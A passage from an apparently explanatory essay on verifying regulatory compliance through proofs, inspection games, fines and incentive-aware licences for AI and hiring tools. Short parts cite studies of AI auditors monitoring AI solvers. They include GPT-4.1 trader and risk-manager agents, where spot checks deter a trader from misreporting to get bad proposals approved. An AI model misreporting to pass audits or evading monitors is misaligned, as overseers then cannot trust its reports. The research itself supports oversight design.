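Lewis-Sandy used the proof system Lean to check the algebra behind the results, but assumed that the audit's weights match the community's. In the model, once nearly everyone uses the audited agent, the community never abandons it, so bad weights become permanent. A regulator that publishes φ should at least keep the power to revise it.

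A compliance proof also needs true inputs, which Avni and colleagues treat as a separate problem. This problem has a fairly good answer, because φ can require records signed by parties with little reason to lie, such as the jobs board, which could sign its own list of applicants. If a signed record turned out to be false, the signer would have trouble blaming anyone else.

Proof-carrying output does better than most methods at ensuring that the proof applies to the deployed system. Each proof is about one output, so it doesn't matter whether version 3 or version 4 of the tool produced it, and nobody has to prove anything about a neural network. The vendor's unannounced update in April would not have invalidated any proofs.

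The recorded output may still differ from what the employer does. The employer could record a compliant list of applicants and then score a different list, so an auditor still has to compare the ledger with the real decisions. Verifying selection rates also requires proof that the totals include every decision, in addition to separate proofs about each applicant. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) discusses assumption gaps in cryptographic certificates for models more broadly.

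### Whether the verifier is honest

Dishonest validators are easier to deal with than lazy ones, because checking is cheap enough for several validators to repeat it. Suppose preparing and running a check costs $1, one proof in 10,000 is false, and a validator who approves a false proof loses $5,000. The expected loss from approving every proof unread is 50 cents per proof, so the validator saves money by not checking. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

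The dilemma gets worse as producers behave better. One remedy is for the regulator to plant false proofs. Adding one to every thousand raises the expected loss from not checking to about $5.50, so it is worth spending the $1 to check. *It Takes Two* (2024) proposes another remedy, peer prediction, which pays verifiers according to how their reports compare with one another's. In its basic model, several verifiers examine the same proof independently. An honest proof always looks honest to them, and each verifier who checks recognises a dishonest one with at least some known probability.

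Verifiers could still collude with the producer. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) argues that where nobody deserves complete trust, a protocol can rely on the parties' rationality instead. In its example, drivers and passengers can use a ride-sharing app without trusting the company, because they know it would lose its business if it cheated them. That is reasonable for an app with millions of users who would notice the cheating. An auditor of frontier models may have only three clients and nobody else watching, so the argument depends on back-checks and penalties, as it does for any other auditor.

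### When breaking the law is rational

The remaining premise, that rational behaviour is lawful, does not always hold. In the earlier example, the two software firms earn $3 million each if both test carefully and $2 million each if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns $4 million and its rival earns $1 million. If the law requires careful testing but sets no penalty, carelessness is still each firm's best choice, and a rationality authority could supply a valid proof that firm A's best choice is to break the law.

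Let f be the expected fine for carelessness, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful and 4 − f by being careless. If B is careless, A earns 1 by being careful and 2 − f by being careless. In both cases, care is better when f is greater than 1. With an expected fine of 1.5, the game becomes:

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
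| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A is careless | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each firm now does best by being careful, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be careful. Both also earn more than they did without the fine. If a careless firm has a 20% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $5 million. Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation wouldn't be enough in this example, even if detection were certain.

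The regulator doesn't need to know the firms' exact profits. An upper limit on what a firm gains from carelessness is enough. For example, if the regulator knows only that the gain is between 0.5 and 1.5, an expected fine of 2 makes care the best choice for every value in that range, and a proof can show this. However, a firm that wants a small fine has a reason to understate its gain.

An auditor that checks for rationality can punish a firm for obeying the law. *Robust and scalable middleware for selfish-computer systems* (Dolev, Schiller and colleagues, 2011) describes a later version of the game authority, the software that polices the moves in a game. A legislative service chooses the rules, a judicial service audits the players and an executive service carries out punishments. The judicial service treats an action as "foul" if it isn't the player's best response to what the others did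 in the previous round. In the two-firm game without fines, it would therefore punish a firm for testing its software carefully.

The reply is that the legislative service lets the players vote on the rules, including the payoffs. They could adopt a game with an expected fine of 1.5, which would make carelessness the foul. But this requires a majority of the players to be honest, or more than two-thirds if they can't authenticate their messages. It also confirms that rational behaviour matches the law because of the fine, which somebody has to choose and collect.

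When the same firms interact repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can support outcomes that wouldn't be equilibria in a single round, a result known as the folk theorem. The firms might both stay careful without any fine, because each expects that if it becomes careless, the other will too. The threat of retaliation might also let them keep their prices illegally high.

Even if the fine is large enough, the proof shows only that taking care is more profitable for the firm than carelessness. Firm A may still be careless because it misjudged the chance of being caught, or because its manager earns a bonus for releasing software early. A proof about incentives is more like evidence of motive, which an auditor can use to decide where to look. If carelessness gains a firm $1 million and the expected fine is $200,000, the auditor should take a larger sample.

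### Why some violations remain

The expected fine depends on how often somebody inspects, and inspectors have their own costs. In an inspection game, a firm gains G by violating a rule and loses F if an inspection catches it. An inspection costs the inspector c and is worth B if it finds a violation. Assume that G is less than F and c is less than B. The payoffs, with the firm's first, are:

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
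|---|---|---|
| Violate | G − F, B − c | G, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

If the inspector always inspects, the firm complies. Inspecting a compliant firm wastes money, so the inspector stops. The firm then violates the rules, and the inspector starts again. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, so both sides have to choose at random.

Suppose a firm gains G by violating a rule and pays a fine F if it is caught, while an inspection costs the inspector c and is worth B if it finds a violation. If the inspector inspects with probability y, the firm expects to gain G − yF by violating, which is zero when y = G/F. If the firm violates with probability x, the inspector expects to gain xB − c by inspecting, which is zero when x = c/B. At these rates, neither side can do better by changing. If G is $1 million, F is $5 million, c is $100,000 and B is $1 million, the inspector inspects 20%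 of the time and the firm violates 10% of the time. Violations therefore continue indefinitely even though both sides act rationally.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that each side's rate depends entirely on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the fine to 10 therefore doesn't change the violation rate. It halves inspections to 10%, which raises the share of occasions with an undetected violation from 8% to 9%. Researchers call this the paradox of penalties. For the same reason, a big fine wouldn't solve the two-firm game if inspectors chose freely how often to inspect. At equilibrium, they would inspect just often enough for the expected fine to equal G, which is 1 in that game, and the firms would have no reason to prefer care.

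People don't behave exactly as the equilibrium of an inspection game predicts. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which uses such a game between an AI system that solves problems and another that audits it, cites laboratory experiments with human players. Higher penalties reduced inspections, as predicted, but also deterred offenders more than predicted. The equilibrium assumes that both sides randomise with exactly the right probabilities, and few compliance departments make decisions at random. The paper therefore judges its AI systems by the behaviour they learn, not by the equilibrium.

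Lawmakers can also fix the inspection rate in advance. At a compulsory rate of 21%, the expected payoff from violating is 1 − 0.21 × 5 = −0.05, so a rational firm never violates. The inspector then finds no violations and has an incentive to stop, so the law has to require inspections to continue. The researchers in Gujarat did something similar when they fixed their back-checks at 20% of readings, regardless of what earlier checks had found.

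### Cheaper checks

The formula c/B also shows that proofs can help most by lowering the cost of inspection. If a proof cuts that cost from $100,000 to $1,000, the violation rate falls from 10% to 0.1% with the same fine. The firm may have to spend a lot to produce the proof, but that expense doesn't weaken the inspector's incentive to inspect.

Computer scientists have relied on this imbalance for decades. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) gives the example of proof-carrying code, in which a program from an untrusted source comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Instead of the whole proof, the source can send a few hints, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats, if the recipient can easily work out the rest from them.

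The violation rate depends on how reliably a check detects violations as well as on what the check costs. If a check detects a violation with probability d, the equilibrium rates become G/(dF) for inspections and c/(dB) for violations. With d at 0.8, the violation rate in the example rises from 10% to 12.5%. For violations that φ doesn't cover, d is zero, so checking φ doesn't deter them, however little it costs.

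*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates how the chance of catching a fault grows over repeated audits. An auditor examines 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and notices a fault in an examined control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in one audit and 68.6% over three, if the auditor picks a new random eight each year. If the auditor examines the same eight each time, the other 12 controls are never examined, and the three-year chance is only about 40%. The paper recommends better detection and better-targeted checks over hiring more auditors, and automated proofs could improve detection.

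Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tried spot checks on two AI agents, both running on the language model GPT-4.1. A "trader" proposed a financial transaction and attached a short explanation and some claims that software could check, for example that the risk was within the limit. A "risk manager" audited the claims at random and accepted or rejected the proposal. If the trader gains V from getting a bad proposal accepted and loses L if an audit exposes it, misreporting doesn't pay when

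p(V + L) ≥ V + (C₁ − C₂),

where p is the chance of detection and C₁ and C₂ are the costs of writing the false and the truthful explanation. If the two explanations cost the same, V is 1 and L is 4, a 20% chance of detection is enough.

The researchers concentrated on proposals that were just within the limits. The risk manager approved few of these without the checkable claims. When traders included the claims, approvals recovered and bad approvals stayed rare, even if the risk manager checked very few claims. This supports the idea that a little checkable structure helps honest parties prove their case. But the rules required the risk manager to reject ambiguous proposals that lacked such claims, so the traders who made none failed partly because of the experiment's design. Bańka and Chudziak also say that their model isn't a full analysis of the equilibrium.

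### Testing a rule before it takes effect

Game theory may be more useful for checking the regulation than for checking a particular firm. Ordinary verification checks whether a system could ever break a rule, while rational verification checks whether it would break the rule if everyone in it pursued their own goals and played a Nash equilibrium.

*Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification* (Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge) illustrates this with three computer processes that share a resource by passing round a token. Only the process with the token may use the resource, so two can never use it at once, whatever their goals. But a process could keep the token forever and shut the others out. The designer prevents this by giving each process the goal of repeatedly being without the token. Keeping it forever would defeat that goal, so in equilibrium the token keeps moving.

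A regulator could ask whether a lawful result occurs in at least one equilibrium or in all of them. The difference matters in the two-firm game when the expected fine is exactly 1. Neither firm then gains or loses by changing its own choice, so all four combinations are equilibria, including the one where both firms are careful and the one where both are careless. A company lobbying for a low fine could truthfully offer a proof that the fine is compatible with full compliance, so the regulator should ask for a proof that every equilibrium is lawful.

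Even a proof that every equilibrium is free of violations can be empty. If the players in the inspection game can't act at random, the game has no equilibrium, and the claim is true only because there are no equilibria to check. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the existence of an equilibrium as a separate question.

The threats behind an equilibrium also have to be believable. Suppose a regulator threatens to ban a diagnostic model that most hospitals use if its vendor files one report late. The vendor always files on time, the regulator never has to act, and this counts as a Nash equilibrium. Yet the regulator probably wouldn't impose the ban, because patients would suffer. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) excludes such bluffs by using subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept in which each player's plan must be its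 best choice at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. The paper also studies games with a designated leader, which suits a regulator that announces its policy first and wants to know how rational firms will respond.

These questions are extremely hard to answer in general. When the players' goals are statements about behaviour over time, the problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed to solve them can grow roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the problem's description. If n is 10, that is a number with 309 digits. A regulator can't analyse a whole market this way, but it could test a proposed fine or reporting rule on a small model and find loopholes before companies do.

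### Licences that only compliant firms want

One way rationality could serve as evidence of compliance is through a licence that is profitable only for compliant firms. A rational firm would apply for it only if it complied, so the regulator could infer compliance from the application.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible. A provider pays an entry fee C and chooses a licence, which determines how much it may earn, up to a limit R, based on test results. The licences must be designed so that no non-compliant provider can expect to earn more than C from any of them, and every compliant provider can expect to earn more than C from at least one.

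The simplest licence is a pass-or-fail test. Suppose the fee C is 15 and a provider may earn up to R = 250 if it passes and nothing if it fails, using values from one of the paper's experiments. If non-compliant providers pass at most 6% of the time, they can expect to earn no more than the fee, so they have no reason to enter. A compliant provider that passes 80% of the time can expect to earn 200, or 185 after the fee. In general, C/R is the highest rate of false passes that still deters non-compliant providers.

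The main theorem is that suitable licences exist if and only if the non-compliant patterns of evidence form a closed, convex set. "Convex" means that any random mixture of non-compliant patterns is also non-compliant, and "closed" means roughly that the set includes its boundary. Many rules that seem sensible do not meet this condition.

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for jobs, and the law forbids a gap of five percentage points or more between their selection rates. Tool M selects 20% of men and 10% of women, and tool W selects 10% of men and 20% of women. Both are illegal. A vendor that tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which tool to use will select 15% of each group and appear to comply.

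The regulator can't exclude the coin-tossing vendor without driving out an honest one. Suppose a licence pays separately for each applicant, based on that applicant's sex and result. The coin-tossing vendor can then expect the average of what M and W would earn, so if neither of them can expect to recover the fee, it can't either. But an honest vendor whose single tool selects 15% of each group produces the same evidence, so it can't expect to recover the fee and leaves the market. To keep the honest vendor, the regulator would have to let M or W make a profit.

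The gap rule is a checklist of two items, because it forbids selecting too few women compared with men and too few men compared with women. Licences could enforce either item alone, but not both together. Singh and colleagues warn that checklists often have this problem, since a provider breaks the law by failing any one item, and the combined set of failures is usually not convex. This is a difficulty for AI regulation, much of which consists of checklists.

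A regulator can use a substitute measure, but this puts some honest providers at a disadvantage. One simulated fairness rule limited the gap between two groups' selection rates to 0.6. The substitute measure was how often a random person from one group got a different result from a random person in the other. If the selection rates are 10% and 60%, the gap is 0.5, but the two results differ 58% of the time. Because the measure overstates the gap, unfair providers can't profit from it, but some providers close to the limit stay out. In the simulation, providers began to take part only once the gap fell to about 0.45.

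Another experiment used programs that distinguish land birds from waterbirds in photographs. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a program could do well by relying on the background, which the regulator wanted to discourage. A program trained to perform well on the group of pictures it classified least accurately eventually earned the maximum of 250, while an ordinarily trained one couldn't recover its fee of 15.

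All this assumes that providers know how their systems will perform and want to maximise their expected profit. A vendor with a non-compliant tool will still apply if it wrongly believes the tool is fair, or if it can gain something the licence doesn't control, such as applicants' data. Up to 6% of non-compliant entrants would pass the test by luck. The regulator also needs the power to limit what vendors earn, which the audit laws in New York City and Illinois don't provide. Singh and colleagues note that penalties linked to the evidence could have the same effect, and these would be easier to add to existing laws. An application under such a scheme would be some evidence of compliance, but a regulator couldn't safely stop testing after granting the licence.

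### When the proof becomes the target

A firm that responds rationally to a proof requirement will supply the proof and may do nothing more. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this kind of behaviour with an AI vendor and a customer. The vendor chooses how open to be to audits and how much to spend on reducing harm. The customer then chooses how closely to monitor the system, and the regulator can penalise harm only if someone has produced evidence of it.

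The vendor is only as open as its customers require, because extra openness costs money and helps the regulator catch it. If switching vendors is expensive, a customer has less use for evidence of harm and so monitors less. The vendor then faces less risk of a penalty and spends less on reducing harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", in which the vendor meets every visible requirement but does less about harm than would be best for society.

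In their worked example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing, and it would be best for society to remove the whole risk. The model gives these results:

| | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Switching is expensive, no independent audit | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audit | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audit | 0% |

The vendor is equally open to audits in all three cases, so a customer who looked only at the paperwork couldn't tell them apart. The paper's main theorem on audits is that some finite amount of independent auditing will make the vendor reduce harm to the best level, however expensive switching is. In the example, an audit strength of about 0.42 would be enough, less than half of what the third case assumes.

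The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds because audit strength in the model can rise without limit, whereas a real auditor can't detect more than 100% of violations. If the penalty in the example were half as large, total detection strength would have to reach 1.2, so even certain detection wouldn't be enough. Burnat and Davidson say that their numbers are illustrative and that an audit the vendor has captured adds little. They also show that incident reports and liability for actual harm increase the vendor's incentive without relying on evidence the vendor controls.

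A rule φ could easily become one of these visible requirements. An employer that can prove its recruiter kept every application open for 30 seconds has no further reason to care whether she read them. A regulator that accepts such proofs should use the time it saves to run tests that φ doesn't include, such as planted mistakes.
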